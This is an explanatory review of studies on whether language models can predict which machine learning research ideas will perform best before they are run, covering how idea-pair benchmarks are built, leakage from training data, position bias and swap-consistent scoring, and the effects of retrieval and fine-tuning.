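# Predicting which machine learning research ideas will work best before they are implemented

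## What is predicted, and why it would save research effort

Machine learning researchers usually learn whether an idea works by building and testing it. Since 2025, several groups have studied whether a language model can predict the result in advance. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two proposed methods for jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. The forecaster sees only a written summary of each method, with all results removed, and must predict which method will have the higher success rate on more of the three standard tests. Anyone could get a definite answer by implementing both methods and running the tests.

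Here, a *method* is any procedure meant to improve a model's performance, such as a way of training it, a change to its structure, or a way of wording its input. An *idea* is the written description of a proposed method, without results. An *idea pair* is two ideas for the same research goal, with a label for which one scored higher when someone ran both. A *benchmark* is a fixed task with a fixed metric, so scores from different methods can be compared.

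Researchers judge a new method against a *baseline method*, the existing one it is supposed to beat. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. One baseline feeds weighted word counts into logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and has a log loss of 0.432 (log loss measures error, so lower is better). A language model proposed adding a second classifier and averaging the two classifiers' predictions. After training, the log loss fell by 0.071 to 0.361. A forecaster tries to predict the size of that change, or at least its direction, from a description of the idea, without the training run.

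All this work uses a language model as the forecaster. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. The simplest way to get a forecast is *prompting*, which means giving the model the goal and the ideas and asking which idea will do better. *Fine-tuning* means training the model further on examples, in this case past pairs of ideas and their winners, before showing it a new pair. A *research agent* is a system built on a language model that proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, and uses the results to decide what to try next.

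### Why the order of experiments matters

Many promising ideas fail, and finding that out takes a lot of time. For one set of 35 ideas that Wen and colleagues used, expert researchers had spent an average of 103.4 hours implementing each idea by hand. Agents have reduced the work of writing code, but they have reduced training time much less.

OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Some of the rise in success may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate, and the agents' running time doesn't measure the quality of their work. Still, more agent hours can mean more candidate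 experiments competing for the same processors. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), described computing power as "another gating factor for progress" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. At that time, people at OpenAI still decided which ideas to pursue.

Running every experiment takes a lot of computing time. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection from Amazon of 2,653 experiments, which together took 171,862 hours on H100 graphics processors (GPUs), chips used to train language models. The average was about 65 GPU-hours per experiment, and a single GPU would need nearly twenty years to run them all. The time varied widely between types of experiment. Changes to the training of one very small language model took about 18 GPU-hours each, while reinforcement learning experiments for programming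 on a larger model took about 400.

Suppose an agent has sixteen candidate ideas but can run only three, a ratio that Wang and colleagues use in their own tests. If it picks at random, the chance that it runs the best candidate is three in sixteen, or 19%. A forecaster that raised this chance with a few model calls would help the agent get more from the same budget. The benefit can also accumulate. Bansal and colleagues point out that a poor early choice wastes more than its own run, because it shapes the experiments that follow.

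Systems that generate research ideas now produce hundreds of candidates for a single goal. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) see filtering these candidates as the new bottleneck.

A filter can reject good ideas without anyone noticing, because nobody runs the ideas it rejects. Running the ideas that pass reveals only the bad ones it should have rejected, so an agent's own records make the filter look better than it is. Measuring a forecaster properly requires pairs in which someone ran both ideas, including the one the forecaster would have rejected.

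### What the forecaster gets to see

Researchers use phrases like "before execution" for situations that differ in how much information the model has about the candidate and its context when it makes the forecast.

With the least information, the model sees *only a description*. Wen and colleagues and Mule and colleagues both work this way: the model reads a research goal and two summaries. The summaries that Mule and colleagues use can include algorithms and mathematical detail, but leave out results, comparisons, publication years and the names of authors and models. This is prediction before implementation in the strict sense, since a forecaster of this kind needs no code for the proposed method. (The code behind the test examples does exist, because the ideas come from papers. The model just never sees it.)

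A description leaves many choices to whoever writes the code, so the same idea could give different results depending on who implements it. Bansal and colleagues tested this by having two different language models implement the same 66 ideas. For 58 ideas, the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of the task's usual outcomes, including 25 where they were identical. The exceptions included open-ended ideas, such as ones that did not say which additional data to use, and runs that failed under one of the two models. This suggests that a description largely determines the outcome for short, specific changes to a working program, but that may be less true for a method that takes a whole paper to describe.

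A forecaster may also get *the finished code*. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, give the model two complete programs written by agents, a description of the task and a short report on the data. For the report, a language model writes a script that summarises the dataset, a person checks the script's output, and the model then describes the figures in words, for example by warning that only 8.5% of the examples belong to the positive class. Agents usually write a program, run it and learn from the feedback, and on the benchmark used here one run can take up to nine hours. Zheng and colleagues want to replace part of that waiting with a forecast. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, also start from code and a data description, and train a small model to predict what the program would print if it ran, including error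 messages and the final score.

Such forecasts are made after an idea is implemented but before the full run. A researcher who spends a hundred hours turning an idea into working experiments has therefore done much of the work before getting a forecast. An AI agent writes code quickly and then waits for the training, so it loses little time by coding every candidate first.

A model can also be given *results of earlier experiments*. Wang and colleagues supply records that each list the set-up, the change someone made to it and the resulting gain or loss. Because these records concern other experiments, whether a forecast is strict still depends on the state of the candidate. In the Amazon study, the candidate is already a concrete change to code or to a training recipe, so the forecast comes before the full run but is not strict. Wen and colleagues let their system look up published papers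 on related methods, but their forecasts are strict because the two ideas are still only descriptions.

The most informative setup gives the forecaster results from a pilot run, which might use less data than the full run or stop early. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) describes two forecasters built for a research agent at Meta. One reads the candidates' plans and code, along with the scores of earlier solutions. The other can also write and run small experiments in a copy of the agent's working environment, with its own GPU, and the results then inform the choice among candidates. Its forecasts are made before the full run, but they rely partly on experiments. Pilot runs also use processor time, which reduces the net saving.

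Accuracy figures from different studies are often not comparable, even when the task in both is to pick the better of two candidates, because the models may be given different information. One might get two complete programs and a report on the data, while another gets two summaries.

### Performance, margin and novelty

Studies also differ in what they count as a correct prediction. Wen and colleagues define the better idea as the one that wins on most benchmarks, which reduces the effect of noise in any single comparison. Mule and colleagues object that this can hide real differences, and ask about one named benchmark at a time. Their objection has some force for a researcher with a particular application in mind, because a jailbreaking method that wins on two tests out of three is still the wrong choice for someone who cares about the third.

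Other groups ask for a number. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025)

 is an early example, in which models estimate a benchmark score from a text description. Bansal and colleagues ask for the new score after a change, and Wang and colleagues for the expected gain. Foster and colleagues went the other way. In their first trials language models were unreliable at forecasting absolute scores, so they had the model choose between candidates instead. The drawback of a bare choice, as Bansal and colleagues note, is that it hides the margin. The margin matters most when runs are expensive, since a tiny expected gain may not justify 400 GPU-hours even if the candidate is the best on offer.

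Most earlier systems for judging ideas produced ratings of novelty or excitement instead of these quantities. Mule and colleagues call such ratings proxies, because an original and well-argued idea can still fail in practice. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes two relevant studies led by Chenglei Si, a co-author of the Wen paper. Expert reviewers judged ideas from a language model to be significantly more novel than ideas from human researchers, and expected the model's ideas to be more effective, with an average score of 6.00 against 4.83. After researchers had carried out the ideas and evaluators could see the experimental results, the effectiveness scores were 4.13 for the model's ideas and 4.78 for the human ones. The model's ideas lost their early lead, but the later gap is not statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point, so the studies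 do not establish that the human ideas were better.

An idea that seems likely to win on a benchmark isn't necessarily interesting, since a routine adjustment can beat a bold proposal. An agent that ranked ideas only by expected score might well drift towards safe, incremental changes.

The table lists the main studies by date. The first, BrainBench, is a neuroscience forerunner with a different task, in which models had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) uses predicted outcomes in place of real experiments while training an agent. In that title and others, a "world model" is a learned substitute for an environment. The table omits *TasteVal* (2026) because it measures a related skill, how efficiently models choose experiments compared with human experts.

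| Date | Study | Prediction | Information available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | BrainBench | Which of two versions of a neuroscience abstract has the real results | The abstract's background and methods |
| June 2025 | Wen and colleagues | Which of two ideas wins on more benchmarks | Descriptions, plus retrieved papers |
| September 2025 | *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* | A benchmark score | A text description |
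| January 2026 | Zheng and colleagues | The better of two programs | Task, code and a data report |
| May 2026 | Mule and colleagues | Which of two ideas scores higher on one named benchmark | Descriptions |
| August 2026 | Foster and colleagues | The most promising candidate for an agent to run | Plans, code and earlier results; pilot runs in one version |
| August 2026 | *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* | The outcome of an agent's experiment, as a training reward | The experiment the agent would otherwise execute |
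| October 2026 | Ko and colleagues | A program's printed output, including its score | Code and a data description |
| October 2026 | Wang and colleagues | The gain from a change | The set-up and the change, with or without earlier results |
| October 2026 | Bansal and colleagues | The score after a change | Task, current code and score, the idea, usually its code |

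## Building a test: idea pairs, known winners and a scoring rule

Expert researchers needed about a hundred hours per idea, so building and running both ideas in a thousand pairs would take about a hundred working years. Wen et al. and Mule et al. therefore took both the ideas and the winners from existing research. The two groups chose different results to compare and different years to test on, and both choices affect what a high score means.

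### Pairs from within one paper

Most machine learning papers contain a table comparing the proposed method with several existing ones. Wen and colleagues start with conference papers that report such results. A language model reads each paper, extracts the scores, and summarizes each method without saying how well it performed. Two methods can form a pair only if the same paper reports results for both.

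The idea that does better on most benchmarks is labeled the winner, so each pair needs results on at least three. If the two ideas win on the same number of benchmarks, the pair has no winner and is excluded from the test.

Comparing methods within one paper helps because the same authors ran both, usually on the same data and with the same underlying model, so a difference in score mostly reflects a difference in method. The comparison is still imperfect, because authors have more reason to tune their own method than the one they hope to beat. Their own method also usually wins, so a forecaster that can identify it can often pick the winner without judging the ideas.

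A majority vote across three benchmarks can cut the number of wrong labels by about half. If random variation between training runs produces the wrong winner on any one benchmark one time in five, and the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about one time in ten. Real errors are probably less independent, because one lucky training run can raise a method's scores on all three benchmarks.

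A language model that extracts results from papers can also mistake the losing method for the winner. For example, it may assume that higher perplexity is better, when perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The extraction also produced numbers that weren't in the paper and confused metric names with benchmark names. Some pairs were unfair because the paper had included one method only as an upper or lower limit, under conditions that the other did not share. Sixteen students checked the test pairs in four rounds, rewriting or removing the bad ones, and the share of mislabelled pairs they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. If about 2.5% of the pairs were still mislabelled, even a perfect forecaster would score only 97% or 98%.

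This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, according to the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference. Mule and colleagues later obtained the test set from its makers and counted 1,750 pairs. The two groups' results on this test may therefore not cover exactly the same pairs.

### Pairs from public leaderboards

Mule and colleagues copied the records of Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods on thousands of benchmarks, shortly before it shut down. From 1,918 leaderboards for natural language processing (machine learning that deals with text), they traced 5,713 papers reporting the results. Some of these papers only tested methods that others had invented, and would have described them in little detail. The researchers therefore used a language model to search for the paper that introduced each method, and two experts checked the cases where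 its answer was uncertain. This added 908 papers.

Another round of extraction produced the 9,722 ideas and a research goal for each benchmark, which states what the benchmark measures. For the test set, people compared the summaries with the original papers. About 4% were incomplete and about 8% contained errors. In one summary with an error, the language model had wrongly added an adversarial training component to a method that was ordinary fine-tuning of BERT, an early language model. The checkers also looked for leftover statements about results, which would have revealed the answer.

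To decide the winner, Mule and colleagues compute a *unified score* for every entry on a leaderboard. They rescale each metric so that the worst entry gets 0 and the best gets 1, flip metrics where lower is better, and average the metrics when there are several. About 85% of the benchmarks have a single metric. They then remove entries until ranking by unified score matches the leaderboard's own ranking.

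They also use the score to sort pairs by difficulty. For each leaderboard they calculate the standard deviation of the unified scores, a measure of how widely the entries spread, and express the gap between two ideas as a multiple of it:

| Tier | Gap, in standard deviations | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.8 to 1.2 | 6,120 | 494 |
| Medium | 1.8 to 2.2 | 3,461 | 284 |
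| Easy | 2.8 to 3.2 | 1,038 | 91 |

That makes 11,488 pairs in total, of which 869 are for testing. (*Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, an earlier version of the same work, has the same number of pairs and is not a separate replication.) Pairs with gaps outside the three ranges do not appear, which matters most for the closest pairs.

On an invented leaderboard with accuracies of 60, 80, 84, 88 and 90%, the standard deviation is about 10.8 points, much of it due to the 60% entry. The top two methods are only 0.2 standard deviations apart, so that pair is excluded. Only two of the ten possible pairs remain, 90 against 80 and 80 against 60. A researcher deciding whether to build something would often want to know whether it will beat the current best method, perhaps by a point or two. Even the "hard" tier contains few such comparisons.

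### What each kind of label costs

Leaderboard entries come from different papers, which may have used different amounts of data, different underlying models and different tuning budgets. Each score therefore reflects the whole system, and an ordinary idea can beat a clever one because it was tested with a model ten times larger. The summaries leave out model names, so the forecaster may be unable to tell when this has happened. It may also learn to guess the size of the system from the style of the description, which has little to do with judging ideas. Pairing ideas from the same paper avoids most of this problem.

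Majority labels hide differences between benchmarks and leave out the size of each win. A method that wins by a tenth of a point on two benchmarks and loses by ten points on the third is still labelled the winner. The choice of benchmark can also greatly change the answer. In an example from Mule and colleagues, the Efficient Audio Transformer, a method for classifying sounds, has the best result on Balanced Audio Set but is well down the list on ESC-50, where its accuracy is 96% and the best is 99.1%.

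The within-paper labels seem more trustworthy for comparing the ideas themselves. The leaderboard labels are more relevant to a practitioner with one application, but they carry more noise from factors other than the idea. A future test could combine the two approaches by taking each pair from a single paper and labelling it separately for each benchmark.

The leaderboard set also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests, because the same idea can appear in many pairs. Ten ideas on one leaderboard make 45 possible pairs, and a forecaster that misjudges one idea can get up to nine pairs wrong. The pairs are also unevenly spread, with 864 of the 11,488 coming from one programming benchmark, MBPP, and about a fifth from question answering. Some pairs concern removing blur from photographs or estimating people's poses, despite the restriction to text.

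### Dates, and what the model may have read

A model may predict a result correctly because the result was in its training data. This is a form of *leakage*, in which information about the answer reaches a forecaster when it shouldn't. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) divides test questions by the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends. The model may recall answers that became public before the cutoff, but it has to reason about later ones.

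Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model with a knowledge cutoff of 1 June 2024. They took the training pairs from papers published before that date and the test pairs from papers published after it. This is a real test of prediction for GPT-4.1, provided the results had not already appeared in an earlier preprint.

The protection doesn't carry over to newer models. GPT-5 has a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, according to Mule and colleagues, so its training data could include test papers from that summer. A model trained in 2026 could have been trained on all of them. If a current model scores higher on the old pairs, it will be hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better judgement, so a new claim that a model can predict which ideas work best needs new pairs.

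Letting a model look up papers can also leak later information, even when the model itself is old enough. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a web search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020. The first result had the wrong date. Another was an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the search only because of what happened in Washington on 6 January 2021. Although the article was old, its place in the results revealed something about the future. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) also warns that later material passes through date filters because the recorded dates are unreliable. Searches for research papers have the same problems, since authors can revise a preprint years after first posting it, and a search engine may favour an old paper because its method later succeeded.

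The main test of Mule and colleagues measures how well a model fills gaps in a mostly known record, which is a different and probably easier task than predicting future results. They group the ideas on each leaderboard by year of publication, merging years with too few papers, and put 80% of each group in the training set and 20% in the test set. They form pairs only within a group. No idea appears in both sets, which prevents the crudest form of leakage. But a model tested on a pair from 2021 may have trained on other pairs from the same year and leaderboard. It can learn from those pairs which sort of method was winning there at the time, information that a researcher with a new idea would not have.

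The underlying models' training data may also include the papers. Mule and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3, a small model from Alibaba with no published knowledge cutoff, and they give several reasons for thinking that memorisation plays little part. The summaries contain no results, so the model cannot copy the answer from its input. It would also need to have memorised which of two ideas ranked higher on a particular benchmark, under the study's own normalisation, across a great many leaderboards.

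This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because rescaling a single metric does not change which of two entries is higher. For most of the benchmarks, the winner is still the method with the better published score. A model could pick that method without having memorised any pairs, by recognising it from its description and remembering roughly how well it did, or even just that it became popular. The remaining argument, that untrained models do badly on the test, depends on the scoring rule and comes up again below.

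Mule and colleagues also have a more forward-looking test, with 705 pairs from 46 leaderboards outside language processing, in areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The results come from papers dated 2024 or later. These papers came out after the knowledge cutoff of Llama 3.1 (December 2023), the other small model the team trained, but some of them may have been in the training data of GPT-5 and Qwen3. A subset with papers only from 2025 avoids this problem for GPT-5, but less certainly for Qwen3, which came out that year. The subset has only 52 pairs, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. It can rule out very large effects of memorization but is too small to establish a difference of five or ten points between two models.

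### Scoring both orders

Language models often favour the first or the last option, regardless of content. To correct for this *position bias*, a tester can ask about each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas the second time. *Swap-consistent accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the model picks the true winner both times.

This makes the test stricter and changes the score a guesser would get. The table compares four forecasters that use no knowledge of machine learning.

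| Forecaster | Right in both orders | Average accuracy over the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first idea | 0% | 50% |
| Picks the first idea 80% of the time, at random | 16% | 50% |
| Tosses a new coin for each order | 25% | 50% |
| Tosses one coin per pair and sticks to the result | 50% | 50% |

In the middle rows, the forecaster picks the first idea with probability *b*, whatever the ideas are. It is right with probability *b* when the winner comes first and 1 − *b* when the winner comes second. If the two answers are independent, it is right both times with probability *b*(1 − *b*), which is at most 25%, though a guesser whose answers are linked can do better.

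Under the two-order rule, either 50% or 25% is a defensible figure for chance. Wen and colleagues use about 50%, and report that off-the-shelf models such as OpenAI's o3 do no better than random guessing. A forecaster would average 50% by tossing one coin per pair and keeping the same answer in both orders. This is also the natural standard for a person, who sees each pair once. Mule and colleagues write that random guessing gives 25%, which is the average for a forecaster that tosses a new coin for each order. A model that scores 50% is therefore at chance by the first convention and at twice chance by the second.

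This ambiguity predates research on predicting experiments. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one. It also presented each pair of answers in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as errors, on the grounds that a model that contradicts itself is guessing or cannot tell the answers apart. The paper described strong models of the time as "just slightly better than random guessing". Whether that description is right depends on how often those models gave the same verdict in both orders.

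A better chance baseline is half the model's *consistency*, the share of pairs on which it makes the same choice in both orders. If those choices were no better than coin tosses, half of them would be right. Consistency varies too much between models for one fixed baseline to suit them all. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which compares research proposals written by language models, swapped the order in 500 comparisons for each of eleven model judges. Ten judges were consistent between 70.6% and 92.5% of the time, which gives chance levels from 35% to 46%. GPT-4o was consistent only 45.0% of the time, so its chance level would be 22.5%.

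The consistency rate also lets us calculate ordinary accuracy, averaged over both orders. When a model's choice changes with the order, the model is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its average accuracy is its swap-consistent accuracy plus half the share of inconsistent pairs. Suppose two models both have a swap-consistent accuracy of 45%. If one is consistent on 90% of pairs, its average accuracy is 50%, no better than random. If the other is consistent on only 60%, its average accuracy is 65%, and three quarters of its consistent choices are right.

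This undermines the remaining argument against memorisation. Mule and colleagues note that untrained small models score 20 to 30% on their main test, call this "substantially below chance", and take it as a sign that the models do not recall the answers. But 20 to 30% is below chance only if chance is 50%, and their own figure for chance is 25%, so the models did about as well as a guesser would. Low scores may also come mostly from position bias. On the 705 newer pairs, untrained Qwen3 scored under 4% when it answered without reasoning first. A forecaster with no knowledge would get that score by picking the same position about 96% of the time. Such a score is weak evidence of what the model has read, because the bias would hide any knowledge it had. Fine-tuning might therefore bring out remembered results as well as teach judgement.

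Training also affects consistency. Mule and colleagues include every training pair in both orders, with the label adjusted, which teaches the model to ignore position. This alone could raise a model's score from 25% or less to as much as 50%, even if it learned nothing about research ideas. Gains above 50% must come from something else, such as better judgement, superficial cues or memory.

Close pairs make the scores even harder to compare. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small models judge pairs of school texts that people had already rated, and found that the verdicts flipped mostly when the two texts had similar ratings. On one collection, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 96% of the pairs that were furthest apart and on 66% of the closest. If the same is true of research ideas, leaving out every pair closer than 0.8 standard deviations raises the score a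 model can reach on the main leaderboard test. The 705 newer pairs have no such filter, so a model may do worse on them because of the later dates, the unfamiliar fields or a greater number of near-ties.

Brocai and Becker also found that an inconsistent model can still be useful. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs in that collection. On the rest, it picked the first text both times. Its swap-consistent accuracy therefore could not exceed 22%. Yet when the researchers combined all its verdicts into a ranking, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.68 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs, reached 0.69.

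## Getting predictions: prompting, retrieval and training

The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask an off-the-shelf model, but this did not work well in mid-2025. Wen and colleagues tried ten prompts, and with the best one, GPT-4.1 picked the winner in both orders on about half of their test pairs (51.4% in one of the paper's tables, 51.9% in its text). OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, did about as well or slightly better. All of these models were given summaries of related papers as background.

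Wen and colleagues do not report how consistent GPT-4.1 was. If it was 80% consistent, its average accuracy over the two orders would be about 61%, which is weak but better than chance.

Mule and colleagues later gave their 869 leaderboard pairs to GPT-5, also without extra training. Its swap-consistent accuracy rose from 57.7% with reasoning effort set to low to 59.6% at medium and 61.1% at high, a total gain of about 30 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster and cheaper model from Google, scored 40.7%. The two small models in the study, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, scored 20% and 30%. Each has about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). GPT-4.1's score comes from a different test, so the gap of nearly ten points between it and GPT-5 does not measure progress between the models.

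Mule and colleagues also report each model's accuracy on only the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders. Readers can use this to calculate the average accuracy over the two orders, which makes the comparison look rather different.

| Model | Right in both orders | Same choice in both orders | Consistent choices that were right | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained | 20.1% | 29.1% | 69.2% | 55.6% |
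| Llama 3.1, untrained | 30.0% | 51.9% | 57.9% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 59.5% | 68.5% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 61.1% | 89.0% | 68.7% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1, trained on labels | 56.5% | 70.1% | 80.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3, trained on labels | 77.1% | 94.4% | 81.7% | 79.9% |

GPT-5 leads the untrained Qwen3 by 41 points under the strict rule but by only 11 in average accuracy, so most of the difference between strong and weak prompted models on this test comes from position bias. Qwen3 was right as often as GPT-5 on the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders, but these were fewer than a third of the pairs and probably the easier ones.

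The same calculation gives no good evidence, on 869 pairs, that reasoning changed the quality of small models' judgement. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering raised its strict score from 20.1% to 25.3%, but its average accuracy stayed at about 55%. Telling Llama 3.1 to think step by step lowered its strict score from 30.0% to 27.4%, which Mule and colleagues call counterproductive, but its average accuracy rose from 54% to 56%.

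GPT-5 was also no better at pairs with a wide gap between the two ideas. At the high setting, it scored 62% on the hard tier, 61% on the medium tier and 56% on the easy tier. The easy tier has only 91 pairs, so the drop may be chance, but a gap of three standard deviations should be easier to see than a gap of one. The label-trained Qwen3 did do better on wide gaps, scoring 71%, 86% and 85% on the same tiers. A possible reason is that the widest gaps come largely from the size of the underlying models, which a model may learn to guess from training on the leaderboards, while GPT-5 could judge only the merits of the described method.

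Adding solved examples to the prompt did not help either. Mule and colleagues put three solved pairs, one from each tier, before each question, and GPT-5 scored 57.9%, 59.0% and 60.4% at the three reasoning settings. They conclude that learning from examples in the prompt cannot replace training. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because they used the same three examples for every question. Fifty solved pairs from the same leaderboard as the question would be a much better test.

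All these prompted models date from 2025 or earlier. In October 2026, Bansal and colleagues still said that models fine-tuned on past outcomes gave the best results on research ideas. But they tested the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on ideas from agents, not on either of these sets. A current model might do considerably better than GPT-5 on the old pairs, though its training data may include the papers by now.

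### Looking up related papers

Wen and colleagues built a search loop that lets a language model read about the subject before comparing two research ideas. At the start of each round, the model receives the research goal, the two ideas and whatever it has found so far, and decides whether it has enough information. If not, it writes a new search query.

At least one of the two ideas is new, so no earlier paper can compare them. The model therefore searches for work with indirect lessons, or breaks the new idea into components and searches for those. One of its queries was "effectiveness of confidence calibration and iterative refinement in question answering". For each query, a search engine called Exa, which accepts whole sentences instead of keywords, returns the 15 most relevant preprints. The system downloads each one, and a language model summarises the full text in light of the query.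 Finally, the system asks the model whether each summary is relevant and discards those that are not, since much of the retrieved material could otherwise mislead the forecast.

The system searches only papers from before 1 June 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, which should stop it from finding the paper that reports a test pair's result. The training pairs come from papers published before that date, so if the system used the same cutoff when preparing them, it could have retrieved those papers and seen which idea won. A model trained that way would learn to look for the answer in the retrieved papers, which would more likely lower its test score than raise it.

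On 600 test pairs, Wen and colleagues compared three versions of the untrained GPT-4.1:

| What GPT-4.1 could read | Swap-consistent accuracy |
|---|---|
| The two ideas only | 42.0% |
| The ideas and the abstracts of retrieved papers | 38.8% |
| The ideas and summaries of the full papers | 53.0% |

Reading abstracts did not help and may have hurt, though the difference of 3.2 points is about 19 pairs and could be chance. The gap between abstracts and full papers is more than 14 points, which is far too large to be chance.

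Wen and colleagues found that abstracts made the model favour older ideas. They also point out that abstracts are too short to include such details as comparisons with particular baselines or ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of a method at a time to see how much it contributes. Researchers use abstracts to promote their methods, and a search that stops in June 2024 can only find methods that existed by then. If one idea in a pair is from 2022 and the other from late 2024, the model may read several abstracts praising the older idea or its relatives, and nothing in favour of the newer one. The full papers also contain the older method's weak results and the conditions under which it failed, so they give the model a less one-sided account. This explanation is an inference, but it would explain why more text from the same papers reversed the effect.

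Part of the gain may also come from consistency, since a model with more specific evidence is less likely to choose based on the order of the options. The experiment doesn't show how much retrieval helps a fine-tuned model, because all three scores come from GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. The small models that Mule and colleagues trained had no access to papers, and some did quite well on the same pairs, so retrieval is at least not essential.

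### Training on past winners

Fine-tuning made a much larger difference. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, giving it the goal, the two ideas and the retrieved summaries, and training it to output the winner's label. Its swap-consistent accuracy on the later pairs rose to 77.0%. More consistent answers probably account for some of that rise, but not for the part above 50%.

The same training did much less for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, which went from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect two causes, which are that GPT-4.1 reasons better in general and that its training data includes more recent research. GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ends in September 2021, so it excludes nearly three years of work that the test pairs build on. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, because the models differ in both respects. One could separate them by giving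 the same training to two models of similar general ability with different data cutoffs, or to a single model before and after it is trained on a few years of new papers.

Wen and colleagues also conclude from GPT-3.5-turbo's weak result that the data contain no trivial shortcut, since that model would have learned it too. This is reasonable for cues that any model can pick up from the text, such as the length of a description. It is less convincing for cues that take knowledge to recognise, such as which of the two ideas is the paper's own method. A model trained on text about the established baseline can tell the two apart, but training data that end in 2021 may cover neither. A lack of knowledge could therefore make GPT-3.5-turbo fail at this shortcut, just as it would make the model fail at genuine forecasting.

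They describe the jump in GPT-4.1's score as *capability elicitation*, meaning that training brought out an ability the model already had. The figures from Mule and colleagues lend this some support. The untrained Qwen3 strongly preferred one position, but it was right on 69% of the pairs where it chose consistently, so it already had some useful knowledge. After training, it chose consistently on nearly all the pairs and was right on 82% of those. Training evidently did more than remove the position bias, but it is hard to say whether the rest of the gain came from knowledge the model already had or from something new it learned from the training pairs.

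Wen and colleagues also tried to train GPT-4.1 on reasoning. There was no collection of good written arguments about which idea will win, so they had the model write several for each training pair, discarded those that reached the wrong answer, and trained the model on one of the rest. Accuracy was 48.0% when that argument was picked at random and 47.8% when a language model picked it. Both are slightly below the untrained model's 51.4% and nearly 30 points below the version trained on labels alone.

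This recipe works for mathematics, and Wen and colleagues suggest that it fails here because GPT-4.1 starts out close to chance, so its arguments are often unsound even when the answer is right. A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the model can identify the winner in 10% of pairs and picks at random in the rest. It then gets 55% right, 10% by insight and 45% by luck. After filtering, 82% of the remaining arguments (45 out of 55) support lucky guesses. The filter works better on mathematics problems with numerical answers, because a bad argument rarely produces the right number. With only two possible answers, it removes just half of the bad arguments.

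### Teaching small models with labels

Wen and colleagues had taken GPT-3.5-turbo's failure as a sign that the task needs a strong model. Mule and colleagues set out to show that a small one is enough. Their basic set-up is *supervised fine-tuning*, where each training example includes the answer the model should give. The model reads the research goal and both ideas and outputs a single digit for the winner, with no reasoning and no retrieved papers. If the model gives the true winner a probability *p*, the error for that pair is

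−log *p*

A confident correct forecast (*p* = 0.9) has an error of 0.11, an undecided one (*p* = 0.5) has 0.69, and a confident mistake (*p* = 0.1) has 2.30. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total error, so it penalises a confident mistake much more than an undecided forecast.

Mule and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training pairs for tuning the settings and made one pass through the rest, presenting each pair in both orders. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained a much smaller set of added ones, a common way to save memory. The training ran on graphics processors with 40 gigabytes of memory each, a setup a university group could afford.

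Qwen3 reached 77.1% on the main test, 16 points above GPT-5's best score on the same test. In average accuracy, its lead is about 13 points. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had almost exactly the same score as Qwen3, but on a different test with different pairs, so the two scores aren't comparable.

Llama 3.1, with the same size and training, reached only 56.5%. This gap resembles the one between GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5-turbo, but the earlier table shows that much of it is again due to position bias. After training, Llama 3.1 still changed its choice on 30% of the pairs when the order was reversed, and the gap is about 8 points in average accuracy, compared with 21 under the strict rule. GPT-3.5-turbo's poor result may have a similar cause.

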